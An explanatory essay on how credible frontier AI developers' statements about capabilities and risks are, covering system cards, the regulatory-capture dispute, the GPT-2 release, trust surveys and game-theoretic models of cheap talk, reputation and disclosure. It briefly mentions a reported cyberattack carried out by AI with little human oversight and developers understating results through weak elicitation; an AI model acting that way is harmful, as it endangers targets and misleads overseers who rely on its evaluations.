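# Credible disclosure of capabilities and risks by frontier AI developers

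## What AI developers disclose and why it is doubted

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, publish a great deal about their products. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, release their major models with reports of the tests they ran. Their executives also give interviews, testify to legislatures, propose rules and warn that AI could cause disasters. Governments, customers and investors rely on these statements because they have few other sources. The developer holds the model, runs most of the tests and chooses which results to publish.

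Many people distrust AI developers' statements about their models, suspecting that warnings are meant to advertise a model's power and reassurances to hide its dangers. These suspicions have some basis, because the companies have money at stake in what people believe and outsiders can rarely check a claim when it matters. Anyone who has to make such a claim believable, or decide whether to believe one, needs to know what kinds of statement there are and who would profit if a given one were false.

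### The documents and the claims in them

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) compares system cards to product labels that companies provide voluntarily. A safety framework is a standing policy in which the developer states in advance what it will test for and which results call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and the company's early 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* refers to it for the criteria a model must meet before release. In a risk report, the developer argues, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level.

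Developers publish incident reports after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that a model built for long-running tasks had failed during internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring access for staff. Launch posts and interviews are less precise than any of these documents and reach far more people.

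A long, formal disclosure can still be incomplete. Quanta traces a much-repeated anecdote about GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, to the model's system card, where OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved.

All of these documents mix capability claims, about what a model can or cannot do, with risk claims, about how likely the model is to cause serious harm given its capabilities and safeguards. Risk depends on capability, but also on who would misuse the model, what stands in their way, and how much damage they could have done without it. For example, if a developer says its model finds unknown flaws in software, a tester can check by giving the model some software. The further claim that releasing the model would lead to more successful attacks is harder to check, because it depends on what criminals do, how people patch software, and events that have not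 happened yet. A developer can make both claims honestly and be right about the capability but wrong about the risk.

### Who would gain from a false statement

Each kind of claim can err upwards or downwards, which makes four possible misstatements.

| Misstatement | Who gains, and how | Intended listener |
|---|---|---|
| Capability overstated | A developer that is raising money or selling access, because buyers pay for power | Investors and customers; sometimes rivals it hopes to discourage |
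| Capability understated | A developer whose model is close to a level that would trigger rules or costly safeguards, or one that wants to hide a lead | Regulators and rivals |
| Risk overstated | An established developer that can bear strict rules better than its competitors can; any developer whose warning makes the product sound powerful | Regulators, the public and investors |
| Risk understated | A developer that wants to release now and avoid delay, rules or blame | Customers, regulators and the public |

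Every row of the table includes a motive, so knowing that a developer has one does not tell a listener in which direction its statement is biased. The motives also conflict, because the investors a developer hopes to impress with a launch post read the same page as the regulators who might restrict the model and the customers who might be scared off.

Exaggerating a model's risks usually means exaggerating its capabilities too, because a claim that a model could cripple a power grid implies that it is extremely good at something. This connection is central to much of the dispute over developers' warnings.

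### The charge of fear-mongering

The best-known accusation came in October 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar". He said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Regulatory capture happens when a company bends public rules to its own benefit. Under the alleged strategy, as described in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Anthropic would use fear of AI to persuade the government to pass strict rules that only Anthropic could easily comply with, eliminating competition from startups and open-source models.

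Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has made a similar argument. Anthropic had reported a cyberattack that, by its account, AI carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator responded by calling for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to scare people and bring in rules that would hurt open models, which anyone can download and run. His worry has some substance, because developers that have given their models away cannot monitor how people use them or take them back, so rules requiring monitoring would burden open developers most. CFA Institute (2026) reports that LeCun would prefer to leave research alone and regulate AI where companies deploy it.

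One can test part of the accusation of regulatory capture by checking whether the rules a developer supports would cost its smaller competitors more than they would cost the developer. An exemption for small companies would be evidence against the accusation, and a large fixed compliance cost would be evidence for it. The test can't show whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a rule that is also a good idea. The critics also have interests at stake. Sacks invests in startups, and LeCun made the accusation while working at Meta, which had built its AI strategy on open models.

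Daily Sabah reported in June 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both floated the idea of an internationally coordinated slowdown in the same weeks that they announced preliminary filings for initial public offerings (IPOs), where securities law penalizes false statements. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, said the talk of a slowdown looked to him like "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash". His criticism differs from the usual complaint about hype because he thinks the companies are trying to reassure the public.

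A year earlier, he had also said that OpenAI's 2025 post on safety felt like "marketing", although that post leaned the opposite way and defended releasing models and learning from their use. He considered it an excuse to put products into the world without proper testing (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

Some critics argue that developers' warnings about AI also work as marketing. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, allows in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the risks may be real. He argues that the warnings sell the product anyway, "intentional or not", because a technology able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some office email. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson adds a psychological mechanism in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The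 Straits Times, April 2026), a column about Anthropic's decision to withhold its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Research going back to the 1940s found that speakers who admit the weaknesses of their case persuade more people, especially educated and sceptical ones. On this account, a developer that admits its technology is dangerous makes people more likely to trust everything else it says.

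Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, thinks the warnings direct attention to the wrong dangers. According to Daily Sabah, she told reporters that the real danger lies in the present: lost jobs, wider surveillance and the concentration of power. The activist movement Stop AI calls the developers' commitments empty words, and some of the developers' conduct supports this criticism. Anthropic's proposed pause would apply only if no competitor used it to get ahead. In February 2026 the company had also divided its guidelines into what it commits on its own not to do and what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but will not commit to alone. Meanwhile, both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks. A developer would struggle to satisfy both Sacks, who fears that the warnings will lead to too many rules, and Stop AI, which complains that they bind nobody.

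### The case for sincerity

Anthropic has denied the charge of regulatory capture. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, found Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge and that the investor Reid Hoffman took the company's side. These denials settle little because they are what game theorists call cheap talk, statements that the speaker can make freely and the listener cannot check.

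Employees who have resigned are more credible on this point. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added, as Serazio quotes, "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon was criticizing the race to build superintelligence, including Anthropic's part in it, and had no obvious reason to help the company's marketing. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, left in 2024 and blamed the company for putting products ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, told Fortune that nearly half of the staff who had worked on such risks had left, as Nolan reports. It would be strange for employees to quit over a fear that was only a sales line. Their testimony is evidence of what staff believe, but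 Leike's complaint suggests that management does not act on that belief.

Dario Amodei and Clark were also warning about AI years before either had a chatbot to sell. Both put their names to OpenAI's February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, which warned about misuse. Since 2023, OpenAI has called for an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could limit the growth of AI capability. The slowdown proposals of June 2026 therefore repeated old positions, which somewhat weakens Marcus's point about timing.

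Warning about the dangers of one's own product would also be an odd way to advertise it, and few other industries have tried. Sellers who use fear normally direct it at somebody else's product. Thomas Edison, who had invested in direct current, spent the late 1880s publicising the dangers of the alternating current that his competitor George Westinghouse sold. A developer that warns about its own model invites regulation and risks frightening off its customers.

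Critics reply that investors want powerful AI and may not mind danger, and that a company can warn about AI in general while presenting its own as the careful choice. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an essay by a sceptic, lists posing as a saviour among the motives for overstating the danger, along with gaining visibility and selling help with complying with new rules. These motives explain grand warnings about extinction better than they explain a routine admission that tests missed something. But even such an admission can be mixed with promotion. In the summary of its July 2026 incident report, OpenAI opened by observing that long-running models can solve difficult, open-ended problems, and went on to say that the failures had reinforced the value of its existing release strategy.

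Serazio's concession seems about right. A warning can be both sincere and good for business, so proof of one does not refute the other, and a sincere warning can still be inaccurate.

### GPT-2

Critics cite the precedent of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) claimed that GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs and beat previous records on several language tests. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, for instance, GPT-2 scored 70.7%, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and human scores above 92%. OpenAI admitted that it took a few tries to get a good sample and that, even on familiar topics, the output was reasonable only about half the time.

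OpenAI said people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse and spam. It therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released a much smaller version. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. Nolan recalls that OpenAI also gave selected news outlets access to a demonstration.

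Specialists in language processing were mostly unimpressed. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. Packt Hub collected posts from the same days, including one in which the AI researcher Mark Riedl called the affair a "win-win-win" for OpenAI. He wrote that withholding the model inflated its reputation and stopped others from replicating it. This is the sharpest objection, because withholding the model expressed OpenAI's worry about risk but also made its claim about capability harder to check.

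OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, publishing a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the intervals were meant to leave time to study risks and benefits before the next, larger model came out. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of the company.

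Outside partners used the time to run studies. In one cohort of a Cornell study, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. (A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would.) OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious, but in November it released the full model along with its findings. Readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. A team at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. The company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but noted that it could not know of every threat.

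OpenAI's later accounts of the episode have shifted. After two years of selling access to its next models, OpenAI wrote that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. Its 2025 post on safety presented GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" from a period when it expected AI to arrive in one sudden leap. Nolan reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who was among those credited on the 2019 announcement, objected. He told his followers that nobody had based the decision on a sudden leap, that the gradual release anticipated the company's present policy, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution at the time. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but credited it with leading OpenAI to release models step by step. Both Altman and Brundage are judging their own company's past, and each has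 a policy to defend.

Critics tend to simplify the GPT-2 episode. In The Straits Times, Olson writes that OpenAI held the model back as too dangerous, eventually released it, "and nothing happened" beyond greater curiosity about the company. The 2019 announcement was more tentative. Replication and the November release let outsiders test the claim about the model's capabilities, but the claim about its risks was never tested, because OpenAI had not said how much harm to expect or by when. The lack of apparent harm afterwards could mean that the alarm was false, that the delay helped, or that nobody noticed the misuse. The episode is decent evidence that a developer can overrate a danger, but considerably weaker evidence that OpenAI faked its concern.

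### What surveys find about trust

Anthropic itself ran the largest recent survey of American opinion on the matter. It polled 51,993 people in November and December 2025 and weighted the answers to match the census. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, according to Tokenfeed's *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else*, and Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* adds that 64% feared job losses. A survey by an interested party would be more worrying if the result flattered it. (A follower of Sacks could reply that a public eager for regulation is exactly what Anthropic hoped to find.)

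Other organisations have asked different questions in smaller polls. Just Capital (2026) asked 1,000 US adults on 18 August 2026 who should oversee AI. An industry coalition was chosen by 18%, while 11% chose an association of industry leaders supervised by Congress and 20% were unsure. People who use AI every day chose the two industry options more often, at 29% and 18% respectively. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 13 to 16 February 2026, 58% of Americans said they trusted AI itself not much or not at all, and 35% said they trusted it a fair amount or more (YouGov, 2026).

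These questions measure people's willingness to let companies decide and their confidence in the technology, but not whether they believe what the companies say. A person can think that OpenAI should not be in charge of AI policy and still accept the scores in its system cards. The low numbers therefore show that developers start without much goodwill. They don't show how far people will believe any particular claim.

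Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI had worsened after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that use rose while opinions worsened, which fits neither the view that developers' warnings win the public over nor the view that they scare customers away. The gravest warnings also seem to have had little effect on the public. Respondents to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) worried most about misinformation, job displacement and data privacy, and much less about threats to human civilisation, which is closer to Whittaker's list than to the developers'. Seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust over the year. However, the distrust is largely confined to rich English-speaking countries, and trust in ChatGPT and in Google's Gemini rose in nearly every market that Morning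 Consult tracked.

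## How much a statement or a silence proves before anyone checks it

A listener who distrusts AI companies still has to decide how much to believe a particular warning or reassurance. The listener can use probability theory to calculate how far a statement should change their opinion, provided they can estimate how often the developer would say the same thing if it were false. Economists have worked out how to make that estimate when the speaker has something to gain, and what to conclude when the speaker stays silent.

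### Bayes' rule

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the developer then warns that it is. The regulator believes this developer would issue such a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were harmless, since a warning attracts attention either way. Of 100 such models, 20 would be dangerous, and 18 of those would come with a warning. The other 80 would be harmless, and 48 of those would also come with a warning. So 18 of the 66 warnings would be true, and the regulator should raise its estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to about 27%.

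Bayes' rule gives the same answer faster. The regulator turns the 20% into odds (20 to 80, or 0.25) and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. The new odds are 0.375 to 1, a probability of 27%.

If the developer would warn equally often whether or not the model is dangerous, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the regulator should keep its estimate at 20%, however alarming the wording. This is true even when the developer is sincere. A company whose staff fear every powerful model will warn about all of them, so its warnings won't help anyone pick out the dangerous ones. Coxon's resignation letter is good evidence that people at Anthropic believe what they say about AI in general, but it does little to raise the likelihood ratio of a warning about one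 model.

Much of the disagreement between Sacks and the developers' defenders is about how often a developer would warn about a harmless model. A listener who puts that probability at 0.1 gets a likelihood ratio of 9, so hearing the warning should raise their belief that the model is dangerous from 20% to 69%. A listener who agrees with Sacks and puts it at 0.9 should not change their belief. Some cynics go further and treat a warning as a sign that the model is ordinary. They would be right only if a harmless model were more likely to draw a warning than a dangerous one, perhaps because the company hid its real dangers and advertised invented ones. If the probability of a warning were 0.4 for a dangerous model and 0.6 for a harmless one, belief would fall from 20% to 14%. This position is coherent but needs more evidence than ordinary distrust does.

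The regulator in the example would have learned more if the company had not warned. The company stays silent with probability 0.1 if the model is dangerous and 0.4 if it is harmless, so silence would lower the regulator's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 6%. When a company warns readily, a regulator learns little from a warning and more from its absence.

An independent test can provide much stronger evidence than a statement or a silence. Suppose a test detects dangerous models 90% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 18 and would raise the regulator's estimate that the model is dangerous from 27% to about 87%. A negative result would lower it to about 4%. Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the test's errors are unrelated to the developer's reasons for warning. If the tester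 just reran the developer's test on the developer's data, the regulator would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

### Cheap talk

The regulator assumed that the company would warn about a harmless model 60% of the time. Game theorists try to derive such figures from what the speaker wants. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey by the economist Joel Sobel, separates three kinds of communication with everyday examples. People choose which diplomas to display but presumably don't forge them, so a diploma is verifiable disclosure, meaning evidence that the speaker can withhold but not fake. A celebrity endorsement costs the manufacturer money and puts the celebrity's reputation at risk, so it may work as a costly signal, an expensive or risky action that is worthwhile only for a speaker whose claim is true. A friend can leave a message with almost no effort and put anything in it, so the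 message is cheap talk, as is most of what an executive says in an interview.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much cheap talk can convey. Its standard example translates easily to AI. Suppose a model's danger is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows this number. After hearing from the developer, the regulator chooses a level of precaution, also between 0 and 1. The regulator wants precaution to equal danger and loses the square of any gap. The developer wants precaution to exceed danger by a fixed amount *b*, its bias, and loses the square of the distance from that target. Both sides know *b*.

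Exact figures are useless here because the developer will inflate them further whenever the regulator discounts them. If *b* is 0.1 and the regulator takes reports at face value, a developer whose model has a danger of 0.5 will report 0.6. If the regulator expects this and subtracts 0.1, the developer will report 0.7, and so on.

A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", and both sides understand "low" to mean a danger below some point *t*. The regulator sets precaution at the midpoint of the reported range, which is *t*/2 for "low" and (1 + *t*)/2 for "high". A developer whose model sits exactly at *t* must be indifferent between the two words, or the boundary would move. The precaution it wants, *t* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses, which gives *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*. With a bias of 0.1, the split comes at 0.3, and the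 regulator sets precaution at 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A developer with a model at 0.29 wants precaution of 0.39, which is slightly closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low". Once *b* reaches 0.25, the split falls to 0, so every developer says "high" and the regulator ignores the message.

The same reasoning applies to finer vocabularies. Each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it, so *N* ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation and a formula for the listener's remaining error. The last column below uses that formula.

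| Bias *b* | Most messages that can carry information | Where the scale splits | Share of the listener's squared error that the messages remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 68% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | None | None | 0% |

Cheap talk from a moderately biased speaker is quite informative under these assumptions. Even a developer that can only say "low" or "high" removes 63% of the regulator's error when its bias is 0.1. The ranges also widen in the direction of the bias. If a developer is known to exaggerate danger, its "low" covers a narrow band and its "high" covers most of the scale, so the regulator learns more from its reassurances than from its warnings. For a developer known to play danger down, the pattern reverses, so the regulator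 learns more from its warnings.

The bias hurts the developer as well. With *b* at 0.1, its expected loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it could tell the regulator the exact truth and be believed. The developer would therefore gain from binding itself to honesty in advance, but a promise would not bind it, because the promise is cheap talk too.

These figures describe the best case. There is always another equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling, in which listeners ignore everything and speakers consequently have no reason to choose their words with care. Nothing in the theory guarantees that a developer and a sceptical public will find their way out of it. (The theorem itself is secure. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct version.)

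Hasani Balyani and colleagues review earlier experiments and note that laboratory subjects tell each other more than the theory predicts. They gave the speaker's role to four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected 12,000 messages. The models conveyed between 1.8 and 4.2 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. They mostly reported something close to the true number plus a consistent upward offset, which a listener who knew about it could subtract. Companies whose lawyers and investor-relations staff review statements before publication probably behave more strategically than students or chatbots, so the theory seems to describe them better.

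### Reputation

A developer speaks about one model after another, and listeners can compare its old claims with what happened. Sobel (1985) showed in *A Theory of Credibility* that such repeated dealings keep a speaker with bad motives honest only for a time. The listener in his models is unsure of the speaker's motives and has to judge them by conduct. A speaker becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information, so even one with bad motives has reason to supply it until a lie is worth more than the credibility it destroys.

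A clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a listener thinks a developer is equally likely to be honest or to be waiting to deceive when the stakes are higher. The listener checks ten of its statements on minor matters and finds them all accurate. If a deceptive developer would be accurate 90% of the time on such matters, it would have a 35% chance of passing all ten checks, and the listener should now be 74% confident that the developer is honest. If it would be accurate every time, the listener has learned nothing from the checks. A company that has reported benchmark scores correctly for a decade may still misreport results for the model on which its stock market flotation depends.

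Honest speakers can also be driven to mislead. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studied a good adviser, who shares the decision maker's aims, but whom the decision maker suspects of being a bad one, who always pushes in the same direction. In his model the world has two possible states, which here can be "dangerous" and "harmless". The adviser receives an imperfect signal of the state and chooses whether to report it. After the decision everyone sees the true state, the decision maker revises his opinion of the adviser, and the game repeats.

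A warning lowers the government's confidence in a developer's honesty, even when the warning proves correct. Suppose the government thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is honest and a 50% chance that it wants strict rules whatever the facts, as Sacks alleges of Anthropic. The developer's tests are right 75% of the time. Assume for now that an honest developer reports what its tests show and that a biased one always warns. If the developer warns and the danger proves real, the government's confidence in its honesty falls to 43%, because an honest developer had a 75% chance of warning and a biased one was certain to. If it warns and the model proves harmless, confidence falls to 20%. If it reassures the government, confidence rises to 100%, whether or not the reassurance was correct.

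A developer loses standing by giving a true warning, because others take the warning as evidence of bias. An honest developer that hopes to influence later decisions therefore has a reason to keep quiet now, even if it is neither vain nor greedy. Once honest developers hold back, a warning becomes stronger evidence of bias, which gives them more reason to hold back. Biased developers also stop giving warnings, since nobody would believe them. Morris proved that if the later decisions matter enough compared with the current one, the first report conveys no information.

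Morris found some reassurance in the fact that reputational worries are certain to destroy information only when the current decision is unimportant compared with later ones. AI developers have less reason to be reassured, because they expect each model to be more capable than the last, and so the next warning always looks more important than the current one.

Many listeners suspect AI developers of bias in both directions, a case Morris considered briefly. If an adviser has only two possible reports to choose from, opposite suspicions can cancel out and leave her free to tell the truth. When the range of possible reports is wider, advisers move towards the middle to avoid looking biased either way. On this account, a developer criticised by both Sacks and Stop AI would be inclined to call most risks moderate.

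The argument assumes that the information is soft, meaning that the adviser cannot later prove what she observed. If she could, concern for her reputation would keep her truthful. The argument therefore applies more to an executive's overall judgement of risk than to a logged test score. An honest adviser can also distinguish herself from a biased one if she dislikes lying, or if she can take an action that a biased adviser would lose too much by taking. Morris leaves open whether listeners should stop judging speakers by their record. Scrutiny makes biased advisers behave better and helps to identify them, but it also suppresses some honest advice, and either effect may be larger.

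Developers also suffer for each other's conduct. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (working paper 1993, journal version 1996), Tirole modelled a group whose members are judged partly by the group's past behaviour, because outsiders see each member's own record only imperfectly. He applied the model mainly to corruption and found that a single period of widespread cheating can leave a group corrupt for good. Newcomers with clean records inherit the suspicion and, since honesty gains them little, start cheating too. In his example, trust returns only after a minimum number of consecutive periods without cheating, so a brief crackdown isn't enough.

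One developer's exaggeration can weaken every developer's warnings. Suppose honest developers warn about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, while exaggerators warn about every model. A listener who can't tell them apart and thinks one developer in five exaggerates should give a warning a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, which raises a 20% belief that a model is dangerous to 45%. If the press then catches one company exaggerating and the listener decides that half of developers do it, the ratio drops to about 1.7 for every developer, and the same warning from an honest company raises the 20% belief only to 30%. Specialists who follow the companies closely can avoid this by judging each one separately. The public mostly can't, and when Anthropic surveyed Americans on whom they trusted to make decisions about AI, the option was "AI companies" in general.

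### Silence

Developers also withhold some results that they could show to outsiders. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such withholding to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Under those conditions, listeners can infer from a speaker's silence that the withheld information is unfavorable.

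Suppose an agreed test gives every model a risk score from 1 (safest) to 4 (most dangerous), with each score equally likely. Developers want listeners to think their models are safe. If all of them kept quiet, listeners would assume the average score, 2.5, so developers with a 1 or a 2 would publish theirs. Listeners would then assume an average of 3.5 for the developers still silent, so those with a 3 would publish too. Listeners could then infer that any developer still silent had a 4. Economists call this process unravelling. It can happen without a law or goodwill, because developers want to avoid looking worse than they are.

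Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that unravelling stops if the listener cannot tell whether the speaker has anything to disclose. Let half of the developers have no score, because they never ran the test. Their models average 2.5, and they cannot prove that they have nothing to hide. Developers with a 1 or a 2 still publish. Those with a 3 or a 4 now hide among the untested, and the average risk of everyone who is silent comes to about 2.8:

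(0.5 × 2.5 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 4) / 0.75 ≈ 2.83

A developer with a 3 looks slightly better if it stays silent than if it publishes, and a developer with a 4 looks much better. The listener judges the silent group correctly on average but cannot tell which members are the worst.

How much remains hidden depends on how many developers have the innocent excuse of not having run the test. Here, a developer with a 3 publishes if fewer than a third of developers are untested. If only a tenth were untested, listeners would estimate a silent developer's score at about 3.5, and only the 4s would stay hidden. Listeners can therefore gain a good deal from knowing that a test took place, even without seeing the result. A rule requiring developers to run a named test and say they had done so would set off unravelling again.

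In Dye's model, untested developers lack a score by chance, but an AI developer decides which tests to run and may skip one because it expects bad news. Listeners who suspect this should infer a higher risk from silence. If the untested half averaged 3 instead of 2.5, listeners would infer a risk of about 3.2 from silence, and developers with a score of 3 would prefer to publish.

All of this assumes that listeners draw the right conclusion from silence, and in laboratory experiments many don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not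 suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on the accuracy of their guesses. In the example with four scores and no untested developers, if a naive listener assumed that a silent developer scored 2.5, developers scoring 3 or 4 could stay silent, and the listener would underestimate their danger by one point on average.

An earlier VoxEU column on the experiment recommended that policymakers help customers interpret silence. Readers of AI disclosures lack the feedback that would help them do this. A receiver in a laboratory can learn within minutes what the sender was hiding, but someone who overlooks a gap in a system card may never find out whether it mattered.

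### What the largest companies leave out

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, measured silence about AI risks among the world's largest listed companies. They took the 100 largest by market value, plus 100 chosen at random from the next 900, and collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from each company. They recorded whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, using a language model to help classify the documents and people to check every classification. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it said nothing about dealing with it.

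Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). Ignorance of AI cannot explain all of this, since 96 of the largest 100 deploy AI systems in their organisations or products. Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between companies' acknowledgement of a risk and how severe 272 experts judged it to be. None of the largest 100 mentioned two of the five risks that the experts rated most severe: the concentration of power in the hands of those who control AI, and companies racing each other at the expense of safety.

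The largest 100 companies include 13 developers of general-purpose AI, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. These developers acknowledged more risks than other companies, about eight on average, but while 11 of them mentioned discrimination, only two mentioned misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals). OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek were missing because their shares were not publicly traded, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish much more about misalignment than this result suggests.

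Grossman's and Milgrom's models fit silence on this scale poorly, and Dye's fits it better. Saeri and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot distinguish a company that manages its AI risks well but doesn't publicise it from one that doesn't manage them at all. They also observe that companies that do disclose get little credit for it and may attract criticism. That would prevent unravelling, which starts with the safest company finding it worthwhile to disclose. Saeri and colleagues invited corrections from 178 of the companies, and 16 replied.

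The study is a limited test of the theory, though. Any company could write in its annual report that AI can discriminate, so this acknowledgement is closer to cheap talk than to a test score. A company that leaves it out may be careless or may consider the risk irrelevant to its business. An acknowledgement also doesn't show that the company has done anything about the risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it addressed.

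### Assumptions that fail for AI developers

Crawford and Sobel's regulator knows the size and direction of the speaker's bias. Nobody knows this about an AI developer, whose motives conflict and change with the audience. But having several audiences can help. Suppose a developer wants investors to overestimate its model's capability by 0.2 and regulators to underestimate it by 0.1. In a private meeting with either group, it could convey only two distinguishable messages. If it must make one public statement and cares about both groups equally, the biases average out to 0.05 and it can convey three. The public statement would remove 81% of each audience's error, while private meetings would remove 27% for investors and 63% for regulators. On this reasoning, a system card that everybody reads is more credible than a confidential briefing, unless the company cares far more about one audience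 than the other.

Unravelling requires everyone to agree on which results are bad. They may agree about a risk score, but a high score on a test of hacking ability impresses investors and alarms regulators, so a listener cannot tell whether a missing result was high or low. Developers also have good reasons to withhold some results. Publishing a detailed account of how a model helped someone design a weapon would be dangerous, and other details would help competitors. Because some developers withhold results for these reasons, others can hide bad results among them, much as they can hide among untested developers in Dye's model.

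In the disclosure models, speakers also cannot lie, while in the cheap talk models they can lie without penalty. AI developers are somewhere in between. A company that publishes a false figure in a system card could lose its reputation or end up in court. But the company usually designs and runs the test itself, and it can lower a model's score without falsifying anything by making little effort to get the model to show its full ability, a process called elicitation.

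A developer may also not know the truth about its own model. OpenAI's earlier tests missed the failures that it reported in July 2026. A completely honest developer might have tests that catch only half of dangerous models and raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. If it reports that those tests found nothing, a listener who initially put the chance of danger at 20% should still put it at about 12%. A better test would lower that figure, but more evidence of the developer's honesty would not, because the calculation already assumes the developer is honest.

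A developer's reputation for accuracy depends on people finding out whether its claims were true, which happens much sooner for capabilities than for risks. Users start checking capability claims on the day of release, so a developer soon acquires a record. Claims about risk may go unchecked for years. If a developer forecasts a 1% chance that a model will cause a catastrophe and nothing goes wrong, that outcome is consistent with the forecast. If a catastrophe does happen, a more accurate opinion of the developer comes too late to be much use. A developer can therefore earn a reputation for describing its models' capabilities accurately while having no record by which anyone can judge its statements about their dangers.

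## Stating a claim so that outsiders can check it

Outsiders can check a developer's claim only if it is precise enough for a test to show that it is false. A company that calls its model "much better at science" can defend the phrase after almost any test result. If the company instead says that the model correctly answers 80% of a named set of chemistry questions, anyone with the model and the questions can check the claim in an afternoon.

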